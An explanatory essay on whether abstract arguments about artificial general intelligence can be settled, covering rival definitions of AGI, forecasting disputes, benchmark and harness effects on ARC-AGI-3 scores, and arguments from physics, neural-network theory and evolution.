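# Can abstract theoretical arguments about AGI be settled?

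## What is being argued about, and what would settle it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, a machine that matches people at most cognitive tasks, whereas a chess program matches them at only one. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* gives as its simplest definition a machine that equals or surpasses humans in intelligence. Few people agree on anything more exact, and the rival definitions matter later because the same system can count as AGI under one but not another.

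People have argued since the early days of computing about whether AGI is possible and what would follow from it. Some of the arguments rest on measurements of existing AI systems. Much of the debate starts from the laws of physics, theorems about computation, comparisons with the brain or imagined cases, and draws conclusions about machines that nobody has built. These theoretical arguments have rarely ended in agreement.

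One well-documented dispute suggests that more facts about current systems might not help much to settle arguments about AGI. In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and others published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and transform the world within years. The same month Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology*, which compares AI to electricity and the internet and expects gradual change. That July, members of both camps spent two days at a workshop looking for a strong disagreement about the near future and, to their surprise, found none. Their joint essay in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, lists what they agree on. They all thought that AI systems could match human experts on most existing benchmarks (exams for AI systems) by 2027 or 2028. None of them would be very surprised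 if an AI system still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris at the end of 2029. They all expected "strong AGI" to arrive no earlier than 2029, and defined it as systems that do virtually everything top humans do, but faster and cheaper.

Beyond that they disagree. The three *AI 2027* authors gave 2030, 2035 and 2033 as their median dates for strong AGI. Kapoor and Narayanan expected that for at least the next 50 years there would be many jobs in which people outperform the best AI. The *AI 2027* authors think that automated AI research will lead to rapid improvements, while Kapoor and Narayanan think that the need for real-world feedback will slow progress. Neither belief describes any system that existed in 2025. AI Futures Project, the organisation behind *AI 2027*, called the disagreement "paradigmatic" in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, and another year of progress did not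 resolve it. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, still defended his framework, but said that a discontinuity such as recursive self-improvement (AI systems improving their own successors) could overturn it. In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, maintained that human and organisational change limits the speed of transformation more than AI capabilities do.

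### Three claims about feasibility

"AGI is possible" can mean at least three things. It can mean that AGI is feasible in principle, so no law of logic or physics rules it out. It can mean that AGI is feasible in practice, so people can achieve it with knowledge, data, time and computing power that they can obtain. Or it can mean that a given method can produce AGI. That method is usually learning from data, in which a program adjusts itself to fit examples instead of following rules that somebody wrote. If learning from data can produce AGI, then AGI is feasible in practice, and whatever is feasible in practice is feasible in principle. But AGI could be feasible in principle and not in practice, or feasible in practice but not by learning from data.

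People tend to overlook the view that human-like AI is possible in principle but infeasible to build with machine learning. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) defend it in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They grant that human thinking is a form of computation, so some algorithm produces human behaviour, namely the one that people run. They then imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect records of what humans do in different situations and can use any learning method, present or future. She has to find a program of limited size that picks a human-like behaviour slightly more often than chance would. They claim to prove that this task is intractable because the time and data required grow astronomically as the situations become more complex. If they are right, the program exists, but nobody will find it by learning from data. *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic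 Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024) disputes the proof. Even if the proof fails, the position is coherent, and pointing out that brains are computers does not refute it.

The physicist David Deutsch reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. In an essay on the Oxford Martin School's website, he argues that AGI must be possible because computation is universal, meaning that a computer can in principle emulate any physical process to any desired precision. Yet Deutsch (2019) also holds that Bayesian updating, the standard rule for revising probabilities given new evidence, can only tune or choose among existing guesses, not produce new ones. In a recorded talk, Deutsch and Siskin's *Knowledge Creation and its Risks*, he called AGI inevitable but very hard, and denied that progress in AI is progress towards it.

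Distinguishing these claims also helps in interpreting people who call AGI "impossible". Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, argue that AGI is mathematically impossible. Yet in answering the argument from physics, they say their thesis is compatible with simulating a brain in principle. They object that nobody can obtain the necessary model, which would include the equations, parameters and starting state of roughly 10<sup>26</sup> interacting particles. They are therefore denying that AGI is feasible in practice by any method, and a proof that physics is computable would not refute this claim.

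### Validity and soundness

An argument is valid if its premises could not all be true while its conclusion was false. It is sound if it is valid and its premises are in fact true. Validity is about the link between premises and conclusion, so a valid argument can start from nonsense. Here is the argument from physics, more or less as Landgrebe and Smith reconstruct it:

1. The human brain is a finite physical system.
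2. Physical laws govern how it changes over time.
3. A universal quantum computer can simulate any such system to whatever precision one likes.

Therefore no barrier in principle stands in the way of simulating a brain.

Because the argument is valid, anyone who rejects its conclusion must reject at least one of its three premises. Landgrebe and Smith reject the third, on the ground that it is an unproved conjecture about physics. No one has changed sides, but the argument has been useful even to people who think it unsound. It has moved the dispute from AGI, where nobody knows what a good answer looks like, to a question about physics, where people have some idea how to find one.

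An invalid argument doesn't help locate a disagreement, because someone can accept every premise without accepting the conclusion. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of claims that AGI is here or close, gives an example in *OpenAI's amazing — but vastly oversold — new model Astra*. In August 2026, people excited by the model's mathematics argued that because Astra is superb at certain mathematical problems, general intelligence must be here or close. Marcus calls this the fallacy of composition, which means assuming that what is true of a part is true of the whole. One can repair the argument by adding a premise, for instance that a machine that masters hard mathematics will soon master everything else. Marcus disputes that premise because software can check mathematical answers and generate endless correct examples to train on, but can do neither for military strategy.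 His objections don't show that Astra falls short of AGI, since a bad argument can have a true conclusion.

### What "settled" can mean

Mathematicians settle questions by proof. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Computers had checked exponents into the millions without finding an exception, but the question stayed open until Andrew Wiles proved the theorem for all exponents in the 1990s. In *Impossibility Results in AI*, Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) group this theorem with those of Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing as the best-known examples of proving that something cannot be done. Proof is the most conclusive way to settle a question, but it covers only the claim as stated, so the wording matters. Their survey of results about AI found some theorems too specific to apply widely and others that rest on unstated assumptions.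 They also ask how "superhuman" is defined in a theorem about the unpredictability of superhuman AI.

Questions about the world usually need observation to settle them. In the third century BC Aristarchus proposed that the Earth goes round the Sun. If it does, the nearer stars should seem to shift during the year as the Earth moves, an effect called stellar parallax. Nobody could see any shift, and the Athenians dismissed the idea. According to the notes to Dwarkesh Podcast's *Michael Nielsen*, the first successful measurement of parallax came in 1838, about 2,000 years later.

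Astronomers had accepted a moving Earth long before 1838, on the strength of Kepler's and Newton's work. Lasting agreement among informed people is a third way to settle a question. The common descent of living things is perhaps a cleaner example. No proof or single observation established it, but within a few decades of Darwin's 1859 book most biologists had accepted it on evidence from fossils, anatomy and geography, and they still do. Agreement is the weakest of the three ways, because informed people can agree and be wrong, as most of them were for well over a thousand years in believing that the Earth stood still.

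People can still say how sure they are about an unsettled question. A credence is a degree of belief expressed as a probability, from 0 for certainly false to 1 for certainly true. When Kokotajlo gives 2030 as his median date for strong AGI, he is reporting a credence of about one half that it will exist by then. His median was 2028 when *AI 2027* came out and later moved to 2030. In the same months, Lifland's moved from 2031 to 2035 and Larsen's from 2031 to 2033. All three changed their estimates because of events and a better forecasting model, without anyone having refuted anyone else.

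Credences have to respect logic. A person who gives 0.5 to "learning from data will get there" cannot give less than 0.5 to "AGI is feasible in practice", because the first claim implies the second. Similarly, the doubt about a valid argument's conclusion cannot exceed the sum of the doubts about its premises. With three premises at 0.9 each, the doubts add up to 0.3, so the conclusion must get at least 0.7. With ten such premises, the doubts add up to 1, so the argument sets no minimum above zero, even if every step looks plausible. The conclusion may still be likely for other reasons. Long chains of reasoning about the future of AI are vulnerable to this problem.

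### Why a failed prediction rarely kills a theory

The Athenians argued that if the Earth moved, they would see the stars shift, and since they saw no shift, the Earth did not move. Their reasoning was valid, but it relied on a false premise they had little reason to doubt, that the stars were near enough for the shift to be visible. Even for the nearest star beyond the Sun, the shift is less than one second of arc, far too small to see with the naked eye.

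The French physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out in 1906 that a theory by itself seldom predicts anything observable. It needs auxiliary assumptions about such things as instruments, distances and background conditions. If theory T and assumptions A together imply observation O, and O doesn't happen, we can conclude only that T and A are not both true. Logic alone doesn't determine which to give up, so a defender of T can always blame A.

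Duhem's point comes up often in arguments about AGI. Suppose someone thinks machines can't acquire general abilities, and a model then scores 80% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. Landgrebe and Smith blame the assumption that the test measures ability. This is a fair use of Duhem's point rather than an excuse, because they have independent evidence that the assumption is faulty. OpenAI stopped reporting results on the test in February 2026, after its staff found that several companies' models could reproduce some of the reference solutions, a strong sign that the answers had leaked into the training data. But the same audit also looked at 138 problems that a strong model often failed, and found material flaws in 59.4% of them, including tests that rejected correct solutions. The test was therefore faulty in both directions, since leaked answers make a model look better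 than it is and flaws of this sort make it look worse.

The two camps of 2025 both expected high benchmark scores, so the scores alone could not settle which camp was right. Kapoor and Narayanan said in advance that high scores would not mean that the underlying jobs were easy to automate.

Some people have tried to specify in advance what observation would settle the question. SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI* describes a public conversation on 24 September 2025 in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the physicist David Deutsch to suppose that a future model, GPT-8, solved quantum gravity and could tell the story of how it did so and why it chose that problem. Deutsch said that this would convince him, although he denies that one can test for AGI as one tests software, according to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues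 that true general intelligence starts with having your*. Albergotti (2026), in *Demis Hassabis on the link between AI for art and AI for*, reports that Hassabis, of Google DeepMind, has an "Einstein test", in which a system would have to rediscover relativity from only the evidence that Einstein had.

People with different views rarely name an observation they would both accept, and it's welcome when they do. But such tests still rest on auxiliary assumptions. Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says GPT-8 will be true AGI if it* raises the obvious one, that a system that solved quantum gravity would also be good at a wide range of other things. The Einstein test needs training data with no trace of relativity, which would mean leaving out most physics written since 1905.

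### "No machine ever" and "some machine someday"

The logical form of the boldest claims on each side creates a further problem. "No machine will ever be an AGI" is a universal claim, about every machine that anyone will ever build. Its denial, "Some machine will someday be an AGI", is an existential claim, which needs only one. A single success would refute the first claim and establish the second, but no finite number of failures could settle the question the other way, because the next machine might still succeed.

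Landgrebe and Smith describe their claim that AGI is impossible as "modal and universal", modal because it concerns what could happen as well as what does, and they concede that broken benchmarks do not vindicate it. Observation could refute such a claim but can't establish it, so they need an argument from mathematics. Their opponents could prove AGI possible by building it, and failure to build it can't refute them because their claim has no deadline. Deutsch is therefore consistent when he says in his Oxford Martin School essay that the search for AGI had made no progress whatever in six decades, and also that AGI must be possible. Sixty years of failure might still reasonably make us less confident that AGI is feasible in practice, and should make us even less confident in methods that people have tried hard to make work.

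Adding a deadline makes the existential claim testable. In 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky predicted that machines would soon "read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics", and within a couple of decades it was clear that he had been wrong about the timing. The prediction "Strong AGI by 2035" could be proved wrong in the same way, and so could the expectation that people will still beat the best AI at many jobs 50 years from now.

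Even a single success would settle the argument only if both sides recognised it. OpenAI has claimed that the AGI era has begun, but Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* asks whether GPT-6 Astra has demonstrated general intelligence. Marcus, writing about Astra before its release, called it amazing but saw no reason whatsoever to think it was AGI.

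## Disputes that turn on the word AGI

Two people could agree on everything GPT-6 Astra can and can't do and still disagree about whether it is AGI, because they mean different things by the term. More often, people disagree about both the word and the machines, and separating the two disagreements takes some work.

### Five definitions

OpenAI's charter defines AGI in economic terms, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* splits this into two requirements. The system has to be good at many kinds of work, and it has to do that work without a person directing every action. A system that only answers questions, however well, would probably fail the second requirement.

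The same adviser might count as AGI under a task-based definition. Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued in Nature early in 2026 that AGI is already here. Philosophers discussing their article in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quote its starting point, that AGI is a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. Pay is not a criterion, and the four academics don't require autonomy.

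Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, base their definition on psychometrics, the measurement of mental abilities. They define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They divide general intelligence into ten abilities, following a theory that psychologists built from a century of test results, and give each ability 10 points. A system needs all 100 points to count as AGI. GPT-4 got 27 and GPT-5 got 57, and both got zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from new experience.

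Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to weighting the ten scores equally. A system could earn nine points for speed and none for memory, and Reynolds doubts that a system which retains nothing between sessions is generally intelligent. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend reporting the scores separately for much the same reason. But AGI requires full marks, so changing the weights can't affect whether a system qualifies, only how close it seems. A more awkward gap is that the definition doesn't state whether a system that performs only when prompted would qualify, as *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out.

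A definition of AGI can also concern learning rather than existing skill. The foundation ARC Prize tests how AI systems handle unfamiliar problems. Its paper *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Under this definition, a system with every existing skill built in would not count as AGI if it needed a thousand times more practice than a person to learn a new one.

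Morris and colleagues' *Levels of AGI* (2023) replaces the single threshold with grades based on how a system's performance ranks against people's. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, trace these grades to the levels that engineers use for self-driving cars. ChatGPT already counted as "Emerging AGI", the lowest grade, in 2023. Under this scheme, the question "Is it AGI?" is incomplete until someone specifies a level.

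A system that did most paid work better than people, without supervision, but remembered nothing of it the next day would be AGI under OpenAI's charter. It would score at most 90% on Hendrycks and colleagues' measure, too low to count as AGI. ARC Prize would judge it by how quickly it learned new skills. The verdicts would conflict even if we knew everything about the system.

### Banning the word

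A man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the trunk is always between them. Does the man go round the squirrel? The philosopher William James answered in 1907 that it depends on what you mean by "go round". The man passes to the north, east, south and west of the squirrel, so in that sense he does. He doesn't pass from its front to its side to its back, so in another sense he doesn't. Nobody in the argument disagrees about where the man or the squirrel was at any moment.

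In *Verbal Disputes* (2011), Chalmers calls a dispute verbal when it arises wholly because the parties disagree about what some term means. People often can't say exactly what they mean by a term, so he offers a test that doesn't depend on definitions. The parties stop using the term and its synonyms, then look for a sentence they still disagree about whose truth or falsity would help settle the original question. If they find one, the dispute had some substance and they can argue about that sentence instead; otherwise, it was probably verbal.

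People who disagree about whether O.J. Simpson was a murderer will still disagree about whether he slashed his ex-wife's neck with a knife, even if they stop using the word "murderer". But in an argument about whether Pluto is a planet, there may be nothing left to disagree about without the word "planet". For questions of the form "What is X?", Chalmers suggests giving each side's definition its own label and asking whether they still disagree about anything under either label.

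The test has limits. A dispute can be partly verbal, and a dispute over the same sentence can be verbal for one pair of people and real for another. A language may also have no other words for the thing in question. If "good" were our only moral term, banning it would prevent us from stating real moral disagreements. Chalmers calls this vocabulary exhaustion and thinks it is rare.

Words can also matter in their own right, as in contracts. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a report that OpenAI and Microsoft considered AGI to be an AI that could generate $100 billion in profit. They object that the iPhone earns billions without being generally intelligent. That objection is fair for a scientific definition, but two companies dividing up money have good reason to want a number that accountants can check. In *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, Siegler (2026) quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as saying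 that no contractual trigger depends on the word any more and that AGI is a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

### The claims of 2026

Little of Brockman's own claim remains if the word "AGI" is banned. At Astra's launch he said that people looking back in a couple of years would probably date the creation of AGI to about that time, and perhaps to that model, as Live Science reports. Taken literally, this is a forecast of how people will use a word. He later wrote that the AGI era is beginning, whether people date it from Astra, its predecessor or its successor, according to Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026). Since this later claim fits all three models equally well, we learn little about any of them from it.

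Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had said before Astra that AGI was already here. R&D World reports that he meant an AI agent that creates a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars, and that he put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero. A sceptic about AGI could accept both statements. When Huang declared again in September that AGI had arrived, Marcus complained that he had given no evidence and no definition. Marcus offered his own ten-point definition and thinks Astra meets one or two of the points. The two may well disagree about what Astra can do, but nobody can tell until Huang says what he means by AGI.

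Chen and his co-authors do define general intelligence, so their case is a better one to test. According to Erika Johnson of UC San Diego, they require breadth, meaning ability across domains such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth, meaning strong performance within them. They don't require perfection, a humanlike mind, a body, or abilities beyond those of any individual person. They then consider three increasingly demanding tiers of evidence: ordinary conversation, expert work such as olympiad gold medals and PhD-level problems, and revolutionary scientific discoveries. They think current language models have reached the first two tiers, and that we credit people with general intelligence on less evidence.

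In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus reply that this weakens the original meaning of AGI, robust and flexible competence in new situations. They say today's systems lack persistent goals, struggle with long tasks and rely on people to set up and check their work.

Some of the dispute disappears when it is restated without the words "AGI", "general intelligence" and "intelligence". Chen and his co-authors concede that present-day language models don't form independent goals or start anything unprompted, and compare them to the Oracle of Delphi, which answered only when somebody asked. So the two sides agree that the models lack independent goals, and disagree about whether a system needs them to count as AGI. The charge that someone has changed the meaning of AGI also disappears. A historian could settle it from old papers, but we would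 learn nothing about the machines from the answer.

Other parts of the dispute don't depend on what we call the model. Quattrociocchi and colleagues say that systems trained with tests in mind often do worse in real settings that differ only modestly from the test. People can measure how much worse. They also describe a comparison in which people and language models judged the reliability of news sources. The models often reached the same verdicts as the people, but answered confidently where people held back for lack of evidence. If that pattern is general, someone who relied on a model's confidence would make mistakes that a careful person would not.

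The philosopher Tim Maudlin raised a harder case in a comment on the Daily Nous post. He points out that a large enough look-up table could in principle give a suitable typed reply to anything anyone typed, and that nobody would call the table intelligent. If the word "intelligent" is banned, it is hard to say what he and a defender of the table would disagree about, since the example guarantees that the replies are good. Perhaps they would have nothing left to disagree about, or perhaps they disagree about whether the table understands anything and we have no other words for understanding, in which case this is Chalmers's exception.

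Some of the trouble comes from words that change meaning within a single argument. Daniel Story, another commenter, noticed that Chen and his co-authors define general intelligence by what humans can do, but then call it anthropocentric bias to require human abilities that involve a body. *Turing cycles* (2026) makes the related complaint that Chen and his co-authors slip from "general intelligence" to "AGI". These shifts don't show that their conclusion is false, but they make it harder to know what the conclusion is.

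### One model, two scores

On 3 September 2026, ARC Prize published two scores for Astra on ARC-AGI-3, 62.7% and 99.9%. The test consists of turn-based games without instructions. A player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then reach the goal. People can solve all of the games. The score compares a model's play, including how many actions it needs, with a human baseline, so 62.7% does not mean that Astra solved 62.7% of the games.

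The two results differ because ARC Prize used two harnesses. A harness is the software around a model, which determines what tools the model can use and what information it keeps from one request to the next. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model has to decide which notes to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness uses features OpenAI built for its own models. It preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations.

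OpenAI had been complaining about this since July. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness of the time discarded a model's private reasoning after every action, and dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. Its earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had to work out each game afresh at every move. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI had an obvious interest in the higher number, but ARC Prize's own runs of Astra also show a large gap. It tried six settings of reasoning effort, which control how much the model thinks before it acts:

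| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The effort setting made a great difference with the Standard harness but hardly any with the Provider Adapter, where Astra with no reasoning effort beat its own best Standard score by 34 points. The two headline numbers come from different effort settings, so the cleanest comparison is in the top row, 62.7% with the Standard harness against 98.6% with the Provider Adapter.

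Both scores are reasonable measures, but they shouldn't be mixed. The Standard score shows how Astra compares with other companies' models under the same conditions, and the Provider Adapter score shows how well Astra plays with the memory features its maker designed for it. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that its own launch coverage compared Astra's Provider Adapter score of 99.9% with Sol's Standard score of 7.8%. Astra's Standard score is 62.7%, which is still an enormous jump from Sol's.

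ARC Prize declined to call any of this AGI. It had said when it launched the test that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI, and it repeated its reasons in September. The games have a narrow format, deterministic rules and fixed goals, whereas the real world is complex and open-ended. ARC Prize's definition of AGI covers any skill a human can acquire, and the games sample only a few. It also thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness, and Astra did not.

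Someone could fairly object to that last condition, since nobody asks a human player to forget their reasoning after each move. But whether "Astra" means the bare model or the model with its memory features is a question about a name, which people can avoid by reporting both scores, as ARC Prize now plans to do. OpenAI and ARC Prize can accept every number in the table and still disagree about how well Astra would cope with a situation that has no fixed rules and no single goal. ARC-AGI-3 results can't settle that disagreement.

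### Definitions and values

Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart argue that intelligence is what philosophers call a thick concept, one that both describes and evaluates, as "health" does. To call behaviour intelligent is partly to say that it is good. Anyone who defines AGI therefore has to choose which abilities are worth having in a machine, and people choose differently because they value different things. For this reason, the three researchers don't think better measurements would bring people to agree on a definition.

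They find such choices in definitions that look technical. OpenAI's charter treats unpaid work as less important. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak's coffee test, which requires a machine to enter an average American home and make coffee, treats physical skill as essential. Morris and colleagues set out to provide a neutral common language but leave out physical tasks without explaining why. No experiment could show whether AGI should require the ability to make coffee.

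Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) argue in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* that using the same word makes researchers seem to share a goal when they don't. They compare AGI to privacy and fairness, which people also dispute because their values conflict, and recommend that researchers pursue several specific goals instead. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson told Scientific American that the word divided researchers into those supposedly doing meaningful work towards AGI and those with "narrow" aims, such as teaching computers to play games, although many of the narrow projects later helped.

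The argument is convincing about definitions, since data about machines can't settle what people should value. But people with very different values can still agree on how to apply a value-laden word. They agree, for example, that a broken leg is bad for your health. Likewise, a machine that could do everything any person can do, including physical work, and learn new things as quickly would be AGI by all five definitions. The definitions conflict over machines that can do only some of these things, which is the kind we have in 2026.

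### Predictions about named tasks

People who disagree about the definition of AGI can still make testable predictions. Whether or not they think physical skill matters, they can predict the year when a robot will make coffee in a kitchen it has never seen, and they can turn out to be wrong. The two camps at the 2025 workshop did something similar when they discussed booking a flight to Paris. Hendrycks and colleagues make such predictions easier by separately naming systems that people often lump together with AGI. "Recursive AI" could carry out all AI research and development without people, and "Replacement AI" would do almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people. Either might arrive before or after AGI.

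The method still depends partly on values because somebody has to choose the tasks, which is a reason to include tasks that each side cares about. Quattrociocchi and colleagues could object that a published list of tasks is one more benchmark for companies to train on. The parties could answer this by agreeing on the kind of task in advance and keeping the examples secret until the test.

Several disagreements remain after the restatement. People will still disagree about how well AI systems cope with problems unlike those they trained on, at least until someone runs enough tests of the right kind. *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* will still disagree about how fast things would move once AI systems do AI research. People will also disagree about which machines are worth building, which no forecast can settle. Landgrebe and Smith will still reject Deutsch's view that someone can build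 a machine with the full range of human abilities, whatever anyone calls it.

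## The argument that the brain shows AGI to be possible

Humans have general intelligence, and as far as anyone can tell, it comes from what happens in their brains. If a brain is ordinary matter obeying physical laws, some other arrangement of matter could perhaps produce it too. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) count the possibility of non-biological intelligence among three questions that divide people who expect AI to transform society from people who doubt it. They think these disagreements are philosophical rather than technical.

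Here is the argument in steps:

1. The brain is a physical system.
2. A computer can simulate any physical system as accurately as anyone needs.
3. A simulation with the same abilities as a brain would be generally intelligent.

Therefore AGI is feasible in principle.

Few people in this debate deny that the brain is a physical system. Even Landgrebe and Smith call their position a version of strict materialism. One way to deny that the brain is a physical system is to hold that a non-physical mind acts on it. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, finds little evidence for that view, though he has some sympathy for other kinds of dualism and doesn't regard the matter as entirely settled.

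The claim about intelligence seems more open to doubt, because a simulation might behave just like a person without understanding anything. Chalmers avoids this objection by stipulating that intelligence is a matter of behaviour. Defining AGI as a machine that matches people at most cognitive tasks also avoids it, because a simulation that did so would qualify whether or not it understood what it was doing.

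Most of the disagreement is about the remaining option, simulation. Chalmers's own version, the "emulation argument", has a more ambitious conclusion. He argues that the brain is a machine, meaning a complex system whose parts behave and interact according to laws. He also argues that people will be able to emulate this machine "before long", meaning within centuries, and that if they do, there will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human. To emulate a brain, in his sense, is to simulate its internal processes closely enough to reproduce its approximate patterns of behaviour. He concludes that such AI will exist before long unless there are "defeaters", such as a nuclear war or a decision to stop the research.

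This is a claim about feasibility in practice. It doesn't follow from the possibility of simulating matter alone, because people would also have to learn enough about brains to simulate one. Here Chalmers relies on the general progress of science, to which he sees no obvious limit. In 2010 he thought human-level AI before 2100 was somewhat more likely than not.

### What a universal computer can simulate

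In the 1930s Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently proposed the Church-Turing thesis. In Turing's version, a simple kind of machine can compute anything that a person could work out by following a fixed procedure. Nielsen (2015), in *The Physical Origin of Universal Computing*, recounts that Turing gave several informal arguments for the thesis but was uncomfortable with them because they ultimately appealed to intuition. The thesis is about procedures, so it doesn't directly imply anything about physical systems such as brains or storms.

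Deutsch (1985), in *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer*, turned the Church-Turing thesis into a claim about physics. He proposed what is now called the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle, that a single universal computer, working by finite means, can perfectly simulate any finite physical system that could exist. By "perfectly" he meant that, with the right program, no experiment on the computer's inputs and outputs could distinguish it from the system itself.

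Deutsch pointed out that Turing's machine could not satisfy the principle if classical physics were true. A classical pendulum can hang at any angle in a continuous range. One can list all the finite inputs to a Turing machine, but no such list could include every angle. He therefore described a universal quantum computer, and argued that the principle is compatible with known physics if it refers to this computer. The quantum computer can compute only the functions of whole numbers that Turing's machine can, but it can do some tasks faster.

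The argument about the brain doesn't require perfect simulation. Nielsen suggests a weaker principle, in which a computer only has to simulate a system to any desired accuracy, though he adds that it should do so efficiently. When he wrote, nobody had derived even this version from the laws of physics, partly because physicists don't know how to combine quantum mechanics with general relativity. They had worked out how to simulate some simple quantum field theories efficiently, but not the full Standard Model, which describes the known particles and every force except gravity.

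These gaps probably matter more for an evaporating black hole than for a brain. The physicist Roger Penrose would disagree, because he thinks the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce. Chalmers replies that engineers might then build a device that uses the same processes. The device would still be artificial, even though it would not be a computer in the ordinary sense.

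Deutsch regards his principle as empirical, like the conservation of energy. No single experiment could refute it, because nobody could check that none of the infinitely many possible programs simulates a supposed counterexample. But a well-tested theory that contradicted the principle would refute it indirectly. Deutsch gives the example of a theory predicting a device that works out, in a specified time, whether any given program will ever finish running. Turing had proved that no program can do this for all programs. So the premise about simulation is a reasonable conjecture about physics with some known gaps, and it could turn out to be false.

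If the principle is true, then for every brain there is a program that simulates it, but the principle doesn't help us find that program. A weather forecaster who knows the laws of fluid motion perfectly still needs today's winds and temperatures, and someone simulating a brain would need to know how its parts work and what state they are in. Deutsch's original version also sets no limit on how long the simulation may take.

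### What a neural network can represent

Some people argue from the mathematics of neural networks instead. A neural network is a program that consists of many simple units with adjustable connections, and language models are networks of this kind. The universal approximation theorem, which George Cybenko and another group proved in 1989, concerns what such networks can represent. Take any continuous function f, so that small changes in the input make only small changes in the output, and restrict the inputs to a bounded range. Choose a tolerance ε, as small as you like. Then there is a network

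g(x) = C · σ(A · x + b)

that stays within ε of f over the whole range. Here x is the list of input numbers, A and b determine how each unit responds to them, σ is a fixed curve that must not be a polynomial, and C contains the weights with which the network adds up the units' outputs.

To see why this works, suppose a simple case in which f has one input, the time of day, and its output is the temperature. Let each unit act as a switch that turns on at a certain time and stays on, adding or subtracting a small amount. Together the switches produce a staircase that follows the temperature curve, and with more switches the steps get smaller.

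If intelligent behaviour is a function from what people perceive to what they do, it seems to follow that some neural network could approximate it. Landgrebe and Smith reply that the universal approximation theorem establishes only that such a network exists, not that training on a finite number of examples would find it. They are right, and this is the argument's most important limit. A large enough look-up table would also contain suitable replies to everything, but nobody proposes that as a way to build AGI.

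They also object that the theorem covers fixed functions on a bounded range of inputs, whereas people's surroundings keep changing, and that intelligent behaviour may not be a stable function at all. The last claim is harder for a materialist to maintain. If physical laws govern a brain, then its present state and whatever reaches its senses determine at least the probabilities of what it does next, however much the person changes over the years. There would then be a stable function to approximate, though perhaps no way to collect enough examples of it. Landgrebe and Smith conclude that representational capacity is not the limiting factor.

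### If evolution could do it

Chalmers has another argument, which doesn't require anyone to simulate a brain:

1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence.
2. If evolution produced human-level intelligence, then people can produce AI before long.

Therefore, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

He suggests adding "mechanically and nonmiraculously" to both premises, to make clear what a critic would have to deny. The argument is that evolution works without foresight, so people who can plan ahead should manage the same thing much faster. The roboticist Hans Moravec similarly pointed out that birds, bats and insects had shown heavier-than-air flight to be possible long before anyone built an aeroplane.

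In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) distinguish two arguments here. One is that a problem blind evolution solved can't be extremely hard, so engineers will probably solve it too. This depends on optimism about engineers, and they point out that the evidence for that optimism can't come from evolution.

The other argument is that people could rerun evolution on a computer. Shulman and Bostrom estimated how much computing power this would take. They put the number of neurons in the world's insects at about 10<sup>24</sup>, raised this to 10<sup>25</sup> to allow for other animals, and supposed that a computer would have to simulate a billion years of activity in that many neurons in one year. That would take between 10<sup>31</sup> and 10<sup>44</sup> operations per second, depending mainly on how much detail each neuron needs. The inputs they list seem to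 give a low end nearer 10<sup>34</sup>. The fastest supercomputer of the time could perform 10<sup>16</sup>. Ordinary computers were then becoming ten times more powerful every 6.7 years, and a century at that pace would make them only about 10<sup>15</sup> times more powerful.

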